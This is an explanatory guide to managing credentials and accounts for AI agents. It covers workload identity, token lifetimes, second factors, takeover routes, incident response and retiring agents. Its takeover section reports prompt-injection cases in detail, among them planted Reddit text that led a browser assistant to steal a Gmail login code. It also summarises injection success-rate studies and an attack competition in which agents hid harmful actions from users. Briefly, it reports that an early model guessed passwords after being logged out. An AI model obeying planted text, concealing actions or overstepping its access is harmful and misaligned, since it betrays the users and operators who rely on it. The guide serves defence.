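Limiting a credential to certain sites is harder for emailed codes than for saved passwords. A password manager stores a web address with each login and can check that the browser is on the right site. An emailed code may come from an outside mailing company whose address doesn't match the service's, so the software needs another way to match the code to the login. The software should do this matching itself and pass the agent only the right code. If the agent reads the whole mailbox and decides which code belongs where, the limit depends on the model's judgement, which emails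 from strangers could influence.

### Certificates for software the operator runs

An employer has better options when it controls both the agent and the system the agent uses. Suppose Ruth's company runs a booking agent that looks up travel budgets in the company's database. Traditionally, the company would give the agent a database password and store it in a file. It could store the password in a vault instead, but the agent would then need a credential to open the vault, and the company would have to store that credential safely too.

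*Workload identity* avoids this by checking the running program instead of asking it for a stored secret. The best-known standard is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone), and a program called SPIRE puts it into practice:

1. An administrator registers the properties of the approved booking agent, such as which software package it runs and under which system account.
2. When the agent starts, it asks a SPIRE component on the same machine for an identity.
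3. That component asks the operating system or cloud platform which process is making the request, and compares the process with the registered properties.
4. If they match, SPIRE issues a signed certificate or token with the agent's name and an expiry time, often an hour or less away.
5. The agent presents this to the database or the vault, which checks the signature and decides what the agent may do. SPIRE issues a replacement before the old one expires.

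With SPIFFE, nobody has to type, store or remember a password. Otsuka and colleagues note that one agent configuration may run as thousands of processes at once, and SPIFFE can identify them without anyone enrolling each by hand. They consider SPIFFE the most mature option for authenticating agents. HashiCorp's vault software, for example, accepts SPIFFE identities directly.

The vault can also make the database password temporary. HashiCorp describes *dynamic secrets*, which the vault creates when a program needs them and cancels soon afterwards. The booking agent could receive a new database login that stops working within an hour.

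But the certificate proves only that an approved process is running. Otsuka and colleagues write that the check covers "the container and not the content". If the booking agent reads a planted instruction, the process still has the right properties, so SPIRE will keep renewing its certificate. The database should therefore let the agent read travel budgets but not salaries, even if its certificate is valid. SPIFFE also doesn't help with the regional airline, which has no reason to trust certificates from Ruth's employer. For that account, the agent still needs a password stored in a broker.

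### How much a short lifetime helps

A thief can use a stolen credential only until it expires or someone cancels it. If the theft is equally likely at any moment in the credential's life, the thief will on average have half of that life left:

average time left = lifetime ÷ 2

If the operator replaces an API key every 90 days, a stolen key stays useful to the thief for 45 days on average. A one-hour token reduces that average to 30 minutes, a factor of 2,160 (45 days is 64,800 minutes, and 64,800 ÷ 30 = 2,160).

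The advantage is even greater for copies in old logs. Suppose an intruder finds a credential in a log a week after the agent wrote it there. A one-hour token will have expired, but a key replaced every 90 days has about a 92% chance (83 in 90) of still working, if the agent logged it at a random point in the cycle.

Several things make the difference smaller in practice:

- The operator may notice the theft. If it always cancels a stolen key within two days, the key's average exposure falls to about 47 hours, and the token is only about 95 times better.
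- The thief may still be inside. An intruder who controls the agent's computer can take each new token as it arrives, so a short lifetime helps only after someone has removed the intruder.
- Half an hour is a long time for software. A program could download thousands of files in 30 minutes, or use the token to create a new key that lasts for months.
- A longer-lasting credential may sit behind the token. If the thief also gets the refresh token, the exposure depends on how long that lasts.

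The 2,160 figure measures how much less time a thief has, but it is a poor guide to the reduction in damage. It applies best when a copy of the token leaks by accident, such as in a log or a public code repository. Against an intruder who is ready to act at once, narrow permissions and limits on spending or downloads matter more than whether the token lasts five minutes or an hour.

### SMS codes, app codes and passkeys when software holds them

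Most websites don't offer short-lived certificates, so an agent's account will usually have a password and perhaps a second factor. The main second factors are a texted code, a code from an authenticator app and a passkey. When software holds them, they differ in where the secret is stored and how it can leak.

An authenticator app and the service share a secret string, which the service usually displays as a QR code during setup. To make a code, the app divides the number of seconds since the start of 1970 by 30 and ignores the remainder. At 3 p.m. UTC on 5 December 2026, for example, the result is 59,882,760, and 30 seconds later it is 59,882,761. The app combines this number with the secret in a one-way calculation and shortens the output to six digits. The service does the same calculation and compares the codes.

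Any software can compute a code from the secret, so the agent needs neither a phone nor a network connection. But anyone who copies the secret, for example from a screenshot of the QR code in an agent's log, can also produce every future code until someone resets the secret.

A *passkey* works more like the signed requests that some agents send to websites. The website stores a public key, and the user's device or password manager keeps the matching private key. At login, the website sends a random challenge, which the device or password manager signs with the private key. The browser ties each passkey to the website's real address, so a fake airline site can't obtain a signature that works on the real site.

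| Method | Where the secret sits | Can a thief copy it? | Can a fake site capture it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texted code | In the number provider's inbox, which an API key opens | Yes. With the API key, the thief can read every later code | Yes, if it passes the code on before it expires |
| App code | In the app or vault, with a second copy at the service | Yes. The copy keeps producing valid codes | It can capture the current code, but not the secret behind it |
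| Passkey in a password manager | In the vault, which may sync it to several devices | Yes, if the thief gets into the unlocked vault | No |
| Passkey in a hardware key or chip | Inside the hardware | No, but an intruder may be able to use it while it is connected | No |

Keeping the secret out of the agent's reach matters more than the choice of method. If a broker holds both the password and the app's secret, an intruder who takes over the agent gets neither, though they can still use an open session. This avoids the worst risk of letting the agent hold the password and read its own codes. Both factors are still in one vault, so the operator needs to protect it with something separate, such as a hardware key.

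Passkeys give the best protection against fake sites, but consumer agents can't always use them. When a site asks for one, Grok Bot gives the user control of its computer to log in, and the user then returns control. This is a nuisance for a daily task but reasonable for a bank or main email account, where a person should approve the login anyway.

OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* describes the strictest protection for OpenAI accounts, an optional setting for people at higher risk of attack. It requires passkeys or hardware security keys, turns off passwords, texted and emailed login codes, and recovery by email, and shortens sessions. An agent that signs in with emailed codes would not be able to sign in to an account with this setting, which is an advantage for Ruth's most sensitive accounts.

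If the airline offers app codes, setting them up in the broker is a sensible compromise that lets the assistant log in without waiting for a text. The operator should save the airline's backup codes outside the agent's computer, so that a person can still get into the account if the broker fails.

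## How agents' accounts are taken over, and how to limit the damage

An intruder doesn't need the airline password to get into the assistant's account. A broker can keep the password out of the model's reach, but the assistant may still act for the wrong person, and someone else may still get hold of the phone number, inbox or tokens behind the account. An *account takeover*, in which someone other than the rightful holder gains control, usually follows one of four routes:

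| Route | What the attacker gains | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text misleads the agent | A login code, or anything the agent can do while it follows the text | Pausing the agent and removing the text |
| The agent's phone number passes to someone else | Every later code and reset message sent to that number | Recovering the number, or moving the accounts off it |
| Keys or tokens leak from connected software | Access without the agent, often without a new login | Revoking the keys and tokens |
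| The agent lends its permissions to someone who lacks them | Use of the agent's access, but no credential | Checking who is asking before the agent acts |

### Planted text that steals login codes

In August 2025, the browser company Brave showed in *Agentic Browser Security* how an attacker can use prompt injection to steal a one-time code. In the demonstration, a user asked the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser to summarise a Reddit page that had instructions hidden in a comment. Following those instructions, the assistant looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account, requested a login code, read the code in the user's Gmail and passed it to the attacker.

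The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that an attacker could also start an account recovery this way and collect the code from Gmail. He added that Perplexity's first fixes failed. The security company Trail of Bits tested Comet for Perplexity, and its report, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), describes four injection techniques. Each one made Comet's assistant send the user's Gmail messages to an outside server when it was asked to summarise a malicious page.

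These attacks worked because the agent could read strangers' text and the person's mailbox in the same session. Giving the agent a separate inbox limits the loss, but anyone who learns the address can send the agent text at any time. An attacker who plants text on a web page, by contrast, has to wait for the agent to visit.

### How often injection works

Published success rates run from zero to almost 100%, largely because the tests gave attackers very different advantages.

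*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) reports the most realistic email test. The researchers ran OpenClaw, an open agent program, on a real server with a live Gmail test account, and sent it emails designed to make it, for example, forward private messages, switch off a firewall or transfer cryptocurrency. They tested five models with 50 email attacks each. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% of the time against GPT-5.3-Codex, with the other three models in between.

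*ClawSafety* (2026), another set of tests, helps explain why most emails failed. Agents rejected unknown senders however the attacker framed the request. They also compared a trusted sender's claims with other files and noticed when one source contradicted the rest. Attacks succeeded far more often when they added something to a task the agent was already doing. Ruth's assistant would probably ignore a stranger who demands money, but it might pay a false invoice that arrives among forty real ones.

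Persistence makes a large difference. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected 32,187 injections from live web pages that a deployed browser agent had read. The team, which includes researchers at Perplexity, then ran 1,024 tasks against each of seven models. If the original text failed, other models studied the failure and rewrote the text, for up to 64 attempts in total. Results for four of the seven show how much this helped:

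| Model | Original text | After rewriting | After rewriting, when the attacker needed to change something, such as a file or message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

Today's strongest models weren't among the seven, and few attackers can watch how their target responds and try again 63 times. But sending another email costs almost nothing, so an attacker can easily make repeated attempts through an agent's inbox. An operator can reduce this risk by having the mail system accept messages only from known contacts and from services where the agent has an account.

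Rewriting also helps explain why another study found a much lower success rate. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tried hand-written attacks on two models in a browser, and none of 140 attempts succeeded. With a sample that size, the true rate could still be as high as 2.6%. Saban argues that the high rates in other papers come mostly from computer-optimised wording, not from the general types of attack. The same models did much worse as coding agents, where some hand-written attacks succeeded every time. An operator who has tested an agent only in a browser therefore knows little about how safely it handles code.

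Newer models resist attacks better. In July 2026, Anthropic compared two of its models on 129 browser scenarios with the extra safeguards switched off. Attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.7% of the time against its successor, Opus 5. In September, Anthropic reported that 29 of 1,100 attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded without safeguards, and none succeeded with them. Most of the 29 succeeded after the system had switched the conversation to an older, weaker model, so the operator should find out which models may answer besides the one it chose.

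The risk also depends on which company's model the agent uses. On a benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1% chance of success against Fable 5.1, compared with 24% to 53% against most other companies' leading models. But a stronger automated attacker beat Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of 40 coding scenarios, despite a filter for injected text. That attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios. The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. An operator should choose a resistant model but still plan for attacks that succeed.

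### Checking what the agent reads and does

A filter can scan each page or email before the agent reads it, but false alarms limit how strict the filter can be. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate general-purpose model at spotting injections, but it also flagged about 14% of harmless pages in their original web format. If Ruth's assistant reads 200 harmless pages a day, that rate would produce about 29 false alarms. A small detector trained for the job flagged 1.35%, which would produce about three a day.

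Asking the agent's own model to watch for attacks is less dependable, because a model that can recognise an attack may still follow the injected instructions during a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it flagged the same page as an attack when asked about it separately.

Another defense is to check each action before the agent takes it. Zhao and colleagues combined a filter with fixed rules that allowed each action, blocked it or sent it to a person. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate across all channels fell from 27.2% to zero. Of 899 ordinary actions, the rules sent eight to a person and blocked one. Zhao and colleagues had written seven of the rules for resources in their own test, such as the cryptocurrency wallet, so the same software may not stop every attack for another operator. Still, the approach suits login codes well because a simple rule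 can restrict each code to the login form it was meant for.

### Losing the phone number

In a *SIM swap*, a thief persuades or bribes a mobile carrier to move someone's number to a SIM the thief controls. The thief then receives the victim's calls and texts, including login codes. The consumer guide *What can someone do with your phone number?* (Komando, 2026) recommends setting a PIN with the carrier, which makes an unauthorised transfer harder.

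An agent's internet-based number has no SIM to swap, but a thief can get the same result by breaking into the operator's account with the provider, stealing the API key to the text inbox or transferring the number to another company. The operator should protect its provider account at least as well as any account that depends on the number, and ask whether the provider can lock the number against transfers.

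The operator can also lose a number by letting the rental lapse. In 2021, Lee and Narayanan of Princeton University sampled 259 numbers that two large US carriers were offering to new customers. They found that 171 were still linked to existing accounts at popular websites, so a new subscriber might have been able to reset a previous owner's password. They also found leaked login details online for 100 of the 259. Someone with one of those passwords and the matching number could have passed a login that asked for both a password and a texted code.

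US rules give mobile customers some protection. Carriers must keep a disconnected number out of use for at least 45 days, and a national database that opened in 2021 lets businesses check whether a number has changed hands. In November 2023, the FCC adopted rules requiring mobile carriers to authenticate customers securely before moving a number to a new SIM or carrier, and to notify customers of such requests.

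These rules fit agents' numbers poorly. A company that rents out the same number for 20 minutes at a time may never disconnect it, so the 45-day pause may not apply between customers. The agent's operator should remove the number from every account before the rental ends.

### Salesloft Drift and stolen tokens

The thieves in a large data theft in August 2025 didn't need anyone's password or phone. They used OAuth tokens from Drift, a chat product that many companies place on their websites and connect to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Drift's maker, Salesloft, held the tokens that let Drift into its customers' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the theft, and Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, provide the timeline:

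- **8 to 18 August:** The thieves exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts.
- **9 August:** They used tokens from a related product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.
- **20 August:** Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft told customers to reconnect the two products, but didn't mention that anyone had stolen tokens.
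- **26 August:** Google made the theft public. At that point, Salesloft believed that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected.
- **28 August:** Google advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* reports that the theft affected up to 700 customers. According to ThaiCERT's *Data Leak in Salesloft Drift Traced to GitHub Breach*, a summary by Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, investigators traced the theft to a breach of Salesloft's GitHub account. Most of the stolen data was names, email addresses, phone numbers and job titles.

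Larsen and colleagues found that the thieves searched the stolen records for passwords and for keys to Amazon's cloud and the data service Snowflake. If a customer had pasted a cloud key into a support ticket, a thief with a token for reading support tickets could find the key and use it to reach the customer's servers.

A second factor didn't protect these companies, because an OAuth token is used after login. Watching their own employees' accounts wouldn't have prevented the theft either, since the tokens leaked from a supplier. An agent's platform often holds similar tokens for its users' mailboxes and calendars. Operators can limit the damage by disconnecting products they no longer use, giving the rest narrow permissions and keeping passwords out of emails and tickets. Customers who are unexpectedly asked by a supplier to reconnect a product should ask whether someone has stolen tokens,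 and check the logs without waiting for the answer.

### Agents as confused deputies

A *confused deputy* is a program that uses its own permissions for someone who doesn't have them. One example is the chief financial officer's agent that could disclose salaries in a company chat channel. The person asking may be honest, but the agent doesn't check whether they are entitled to the answer.

Zhao and colleagues added their OpenClaw agent to WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack groups, where an attacker mentioned it in a message and asked for something harmful, such as a cryptocurrency transfer. All 15 attacks succeeded against all five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which had resisted 98% of the email attacks. The attacks worked even when the agent's settings barred the attacker from messaging it privately.

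The cause was in the software around the model. OpenClaw labelled group messages as coming from the user, while it labelled emails and web pages as tool results. A stranger's request in a group chat therefore had the same label as the owner's, and even a more careful model could not have reliably told them apart.

This is easier to fix than prompt injection, because the chat service usually identifies the sender of each message. The agent's software can use that identity to check what the sender is allowed to do before the agent acts. A simpler option, as in the salary example, is to give the group a separate agent that can access only what every member may use. The owner can still ask for a payment, but only in a private conversation with the main agent.

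### Working out which accounts can reset which

Suppose Ruth's employer also runs an agent that maintains the company's booking website. The agent has a rented phone number, an inbox, an account with a code host (a service such as GitHub that stores programs), a cloud account for the servers, a payment account and a travel-site account. Each line below shows what can reset what:

```
phone number -> inbox
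inbox        -> code host, cloud account,
                payment account, travel site
```

If a reset message is enough to take over an account, a thief who gets the phone number can reset the inbox and then use it to reset the other four accounts. That gives the thief all six, counting the phone number. A thief who starts with the inbox gets five.

The operator now creates a recovery mailbox that no agent can read, and protects it with a hardware key. Once the operator moves recovery for the agent's inbox to that mailbox, an attacker who takes over the phone number can't use it to reset any account. If the operator also moves recovery for the code host, cloud account and payment account there, an attacker who controls the inbox can reset only the travel site account.

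| What the thief gets first | Original arrangement | After moving the inbox's recovery | After also moving the code host, cloud and payment accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Inbox | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Four settings changes reduce the worst case from six compromised accounts to two. The remaining two are the inbox itself and the travel site, where the company can cancel a booking or dispute a charge.

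The count depends on finding all the connections, and some are easy to miss:

- **Old recovery channels.** Adding a new recovery address doesn't always remove the old phone number. If the number can still reset the inbox, little has changed.
- **The phone provider's own login.** If the operator opened that account with the agent's email address, a thief with the inbox can reset it and take the number too. The inbox would then lead to all six accounts in the original arrangement and three in the final one.
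- **Stored keys.** A code host may contain a key to the cloud account. A thief who gets into one can then enter the other without resetting anything.
- **"Sign in with" buttons.** If the travel site accepts a login from the agent's email provider, a thief in the mailbox may not need a reset message.

The recovery mailbox becomes the most valuable target. A thief who got into it could take over the inbox, code host, cloud account and payment account directly, and the travel site through the inbox. The operator should use this mailbox only for recovery and give a second trusted person access, so that the company doesn't lose every account if one employee leaves or loses a key.

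### Who would notice

If the assistant uses Ruth's login, Ruth receives the account's security alerts. She is likely to read them, but the assistant's logins may trigger alerts too. After ten "new device" alerts caused by the assistant, she may not look closely at the eleventh.

Delegated access protects Ruth's password, but a stolen token may not trigger a login alert, because the thief doesn't log in. The Drift thieves exported data for ten days. To catch this kind of theft, someone has to watch what the connected product does, such as how many records it downloads.

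An agent-owned account keeps the thief away from Ruth's accounts, but the warnings go to the agent's inbox, which perhaps no person ever checks. The agent may file them as routine messages, and an intruder who controls the inbox can delete them.

The operator also can't count on the agent to report an attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which attackers usually had to make an agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. In one scenario, a planted email told an assistant to mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, and success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the 13 models. These rates are probably higher than a typical attacker would achieve, because participants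 could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But the successful attacks show that an agent can take a harmful action and still write a summary that looks normal.

An agent-owned account is therefore the safest of the three for the person, as long as someone other than the agent receives its alerts. The operator should register a human contact with each service where possible. A forwarding rule in the agent's mailbox is a weaker substitute because an intruder can switch it off.

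### Signs of a takeover

- **A code or reset message nobody requested.** Someone may already have the password, or be trying to replace it.
- **A new recovery address, forwarding rule, connected app or API key.** Intruders add these to keep their access after the owner changes the password.
- **A login from an unfamiliar network.** This is often a clearer sign for an agent than for a person, because an agent usually runs in the same data centre every day.
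- **A number that stops receiving texts.** Komando notes that "No Service" or "SOS" on a phone is often the first sign of a SIM swap. An agent has no screen to show it, but software can text the number once a day and warn the operator if the message doesn't arrive.
- **Large exports or missing records.** The Drift thieves deleted their search jobs, but the activity logs survived.
- **Connections to unfamiliar addresses.** An agent that is leaking data has to send it somewhere.

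*Silent Egress* (2026) tested the last of these signs with a small model. The agent contacted the attacker's server in most of the attack runs and in none of 120 runs on harmless pages. These results overstate how reliable the sign is in practice, because the researchers knew which address to watch. An operator's software has to compare each connection with a list of expected addresses instead, which will cause false alarms if the agent browses widely. The sign works much better for an agent that should contact only five services.

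Repeated failed logins may come from the agent itself rather than an intruder. Anthropic reported that an early version of Opus 5 guessed passwords after being accidentally logged out of a service. The operator should pause the agent in either case.

### The first hour

The order matters because an intruder who controls the inbox can undo most other repairs. If Ruth changes the travel site's password first, the intruder can simply reset it again. Working from a device the agent doesn't use, the operator should:

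1. **Pause the agent.** Stop its processes and scheduled tasks, but don't delete its computer or memory, which may show what happened.
2. **Freeze payments.** Block the agent's cards and suspend transfers, since these may be impossible to reverse.
3. **Secure the accounts that can reset others.** Check the operator's recovery mailbox, then the phone provider's account, then the agent's inbox. In each, change the password, end all open sessions, and remove unfamiliar recovery details and forwarding rules. If the number has moved to someone else, ask the provider to recover it and take it off the important accounts in the meantime.
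4. **Revoke tokens and API keys.** Include refresh tokens and every product connected to the agent, even those that seem unaffected. Salesloft's early view of the Drift theft was too narrow, and Google had to widen its warning two days after publishing it.
5. **Replace any secrets the intruder could have read.** Larsen and colleagues advised Drift's customers to search their records for words such as "password" and "key", and to replace whatever they found at once.
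6. **Save the logs.** Download login records, sent messages and the agent's own history before the services delete them. If a second person is available, they can start on this at step 1.
7. **Warn other people.** Tell the affected services, and anyone who may have received a message or payment request from the agent.

In a small company, one person may have to do all of this, so it helps to write down beforehand where to find each account's settings and whom to call about the phone number. That person can work out the order for step 3 from the list of which accounts can reset others.

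It is safer to find out how the intruder got in before restarting the agent. If the cause was a planted email, it may still be in the inbox, and the agent could read it again within minutes. Kim and colleagues also list memory as a target for planted instructions. If the agent saved the attacker's text in its notes, new passwords won't help. The operator should restart the agent from a clean copy with an empty memory and new credentials. If nobody can find the cause, the agent should have read-only access for a while and no access to the inbox that receives its codes.

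## Keeping a register of agent identities, from issue to retirement

An operator can pause an agent and secure its accounts within the hour only if somebody knows which accounts it has. Ruth may remember them for one assistant, but a company with dozens of agents needs a *register*, a list of every agent with its accounts, credentials and contact details. The personnel department does much of this for employees by recording who joins and telling the IT department who has left, but software has no equivalent. *Identity Permissions Sprawl has Reached Critical Levels* (2025), published by Veza, which sells identity-management software, notes that non-human identities typically persist until someone deliberately shuts them down.

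### Issuing an identity

The company should create the entry before the agent gets its first credential. For Ruth's assistant it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | ruth-travel-assistant |
| Purpose | Book and change Ruth's work travel |
| Owner | Ruth, with her manager as deputy |
| Accounts | The regional airline, the assistant's own mailbox, and delegated access to Ruth's calendar |
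| Phone number | The rented number, its provider and the renewal date |
| Recovery channel | The company's recovery mailbox, which no agent can read |
| Permissions | Read the calendar, and book refundable fares up to $800 |
| Credentials | Airline password, mailbox key, text-inbox key and calendar token, with the place where each is stored |
| End date | 31 March 2027, unless the owner renews it |

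The register records where the credentials are but never the credentials themselves. Otherwise, anyone who could read it could use every agent's accounts.

The owner should be a named person, because members of a team may each assume that a colleague is dealing with the agent. Kalyanasundaram argues in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* for tying each agent's identity to an accountable owner throughout its life. The consultancy Infosys goes further in *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* and assigns an owner to every decision between registration and retirement. That may suit a bank, but in a small company one owner and a deputy are enough.

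Wherever a service allows it, the operator should set the register's end date as the expiry on the agent's token, payment card and vault entry, because recording the date doesn't cut off access. Most of the agent's access then lapses unless the owner renews it, which protects the company if people forget about the agent.

It is less obvious whether each run of an agent needs its own entry. *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes a unique, short-lived identity for each agent, because agents come and go quickly and may act for many users at once. A register of every run would soon be too long to read, so a company can instead register the configured agent once and leave the identities of individual runs to the logs. The booking agent with forty travellers would then have one entry, with forty permissions listed under it.

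People will bypass the register if they can get credentials without it. The staff who pay for phone numbers, inboxes and vault space can prevent much of this by refusing any request that doesn't cite a register entry. Agents that employees run on their own computers are harder to catch, and NIST warns that they make it difficult to keep a central record. The company also has to search for unregistered agents, for example by comparing the register with the phone provider's bill and the list of apps connected to employees' mailboxes.

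### While the agent is in use

Each agent should act under its own name, so that the logs match the register. If several agents shared a service account, the company couldn't cut off one without stopping the others. The logs should also record who asked for each action, and the agents shouldn't be able to edit them.

The owner should review the agent's permissions every three months, or whenever the agent's purpose changes. The owner needs to see when the agent last used each permission. To keep owners from approving permissions out of habit, the company should remove unused ones automatically unless the owner gives a reason to keep them.

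Companies often put off replacing credentials because they fear that something will stop working. The operator can reduce that risk by changing them in this order:

1. Look up in the register where the agent uses the old key.
2. Create a second key while the first still works.
3. Switch the agent to the new key and let it complete its usual tasks.
4. Check that nothing still uses the old key, then cancel it.

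On the many websites that allow only one password per account, the operator has to pause the agent while changing the password. Short-lived tokens don't need this routine because software renews them.

When an owner leaves the company, someone should look up their agents in the register that day. If Ruth resigns, her calendar permission will probably end with her own account, but the assistant's airline account will keep working, and Ruth may know the password. Her manager should change the password and either take over the agent or find someone who will. A new owner should have to accept the role, because automatic reassignment can leave an agent with a manager who doesn't know it exists. If nobody accepts within two weeks, the company should pause the agent.

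### Retiring an agent in the right order

1. **Stop the agent.** Cancel its scheduled tasks as well. If the operator revokes its access while it is running, it may fetch a new token or look for another way to finish its task.
2. **Revoke tokens and API keys, and end open sessions.** People who gave the agent delegated access should withdraw it. A person will still need the account passwords for the next two steps, so the vault should keep those for now.
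3. **Move recovery away from the agent's number and inbox.** On every account, replace them with contact details that the company controls. A service may send a code to the old number before it accepts a new one, so both must still work at this point.
4. **Close or transfer the accounts.** First download invoices and check for future bookings, unused credit and subscriptions. If another agent or a person takes over an account, change its password.
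5. **Release the number.** Wait a month or more after the last account has closed or moved, and have a person read any texts that arrive. A login code from an unexpected service reveals an account missing from the register. At AgentCall's price of $3 a month for a mobile number, three months of waiting costs $9.
6. **Close the inbox and mark the entry as retired.** Keep the entry, since a disputed booking may come to light months later. Don't give the address to another agent.

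Suppose the company cancels the number first because it appears on a monthly bill. Two days later, an employee tries to close the airline account, and the airline texts a code to the number, which the company no longer controls. The employee now has to convince the airline's support staff that the company owns an account that a program opened. Meanwhile, the next person to rent the number might be able to reset the account's password, as can happen with recycled mobile numbers. The company could ask the provider for the number back, but only if nobody else has rented it.

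If several agents share a number, the operator should keep it until the register shows no remaining user.

### What a few missed retirements add up to

Suppose a company runs 300 agents with four credentials each. It retires and replaces 5% of the agents each month, so the number in use stays at 300. In one retirement out of ten, people stop using the agent but nobody closes its access.

```
300 agents × 5%         = 15 retirements a month
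15 × 12 months          = 180 retirements a year
180 × 1 in 10           = 18 abandoned agents
18 × 4 credentials      = 72 live credentials
```

A company of this kind is plausible. In *Enterprises Are in Time to Trust Phase*, a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 31% of respondents expected their organisation to have 101 to 500 agents within a year.

The result depends mostly on how many retirements the company misses. If it misses half, it ends the year with 90 abandoned agents holding 360 live credentials, compared with the 1,200 that working agents use. Whether it replaces the agents it retires matters less. If the company retired 5% a month without replacing them, the original miss rate would leave about 14 abandoned agents and 55 live credentials.

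If a search every three months found every abandoned agent, the total would stay below about five agents and 18 credentials. Automatic expiry similarly limits the number of working tokens and keys, but ordinary website passwords rarely expire. If one of each agent's four credentials is a website password, 18 passwords would still work at the end of the year even if the other 54 credentials had expired.

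Nobody is watching these accounts, so a thief could use one for a long time before anyone noticed. NIST warns that an agent pursuing a goal may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access than its operator intended.

### How companies manage agents in practice

Surveys suggest that companies are better at setting agents up than at retiring them. Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals, in which only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents. Security Boulevard's *Managing AI Agents Is Not Just a Visibility Issue* (2026) adds that 59% documented agents' purposes and 68% reviewed their permissions. The report calls the leftover access "retirement debt".

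The 82% in the title is the share of respondents who had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year. Some of them may since have registered or removed every agent they found, and a company that never looked for unknown agents would have answered no.

An earlier survey by the same association asked about policy. Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* reports on 383 responses from August and September 2025, which the association published in January 2026:

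- 78% had no documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities.
- 92% were not confident that their older identity-management tools could handle the risks of AI and non-human identities.
- 51% named unclear ownership as one of their main problems.
- More than 16% didn't track the creation of new AI identities.
- 14% had fully automated the creation and removal of these identities, while 27% did it entirely by hand.
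- 24% took more than a day to replace or revoke a credential after a possible leak.

The 92% probably overstates the problem, because it seems to include people who were moderately confident in those tools. *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance's own summary, reports that fewer than 12% expressed *high* confidence in them. Most respondents also counted service accounts, API keys and chatbots as AI identities, so the survey covers much more than agents. The 78% is more informative because whether a company has a written policy is a yes-or-no question.

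Logging is also patchy. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 28% of respondents could reliably trace agents' actions to a human or system in all environments, and 46% could in only some. The Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent From Human* reports a further survey of 228 professionals in January 2026. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, which covers the same survey, describes responsibility for agents' access as fragmented.

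The best evidence on replacing credentials comes from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Its *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) reports that 76% of organisations saw growth in non-human identities (NHIs), and that only 8% replaced more than three-quarters of the credentials for those identities every 90 days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*, SANS questioned over 500 professionals, and the delays were due to fear of breaking service accounts. The magazine's headline wrongly presents 76% as the size of the increase, when it is the share of organisations that reported one.

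SANS also overstates one of its own results. It says that 92% "fail to rotate the majority" of these credentials within 90 days. But *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026) gives 59% as the share that replace fewer than half, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that 15% don't know. About 18% therefore replace between half and three-quarters of their credentials, which is a majority, and the remaining 8% replace more. The result is still poor, but less so than SANS claims.

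According to Greene, sponsors had no part in designing or analysing the SANS survey. The Cloud Security Alliance analysed its own surveys, but the sponsors helped write the questions. Oasis Security paid for the one on policy, Token Security the one on decommissioning and Aembit the one with 228 responses. All three sell products that control what agents or other software can access. Their involvement doesn't make the answers false, but it affects which problems are measured and which results are put in the headline. Comparisons within one survey, such as 68% reviewing permissions and 21% having a retirement process, are probably more reliable than any single alarming percentage.

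### Why estimates range from 17 to 144 identities per person

Vendors often quote the ratio of non-human to human identities. *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl* (Cabra, 2025) gives 144 to 1, based on data from customers of the security company Entro. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) gives 109 to 1, and Veza gives 17 to 1. In a survey covered by Help Net Security's *Identity security planning for 2026 is shifting under pressure*, nearly half of organisations reported more than 100 to 1.

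| Source | Ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Veza | 17 to 1 | Millions of identities at large companies, from Veza's own data |
| Palo Alto Networks | 109 to 1 | Answers from 2,930 security decision-makers in March and April 2026 |
| Cabra | 144 to 1 | 27 million non-human identities in the first half of 2025 |
| Help Net Security | Above 100 to 1 at nearly half of organisations, and 500 to 1 in some sectors | Survey answers |

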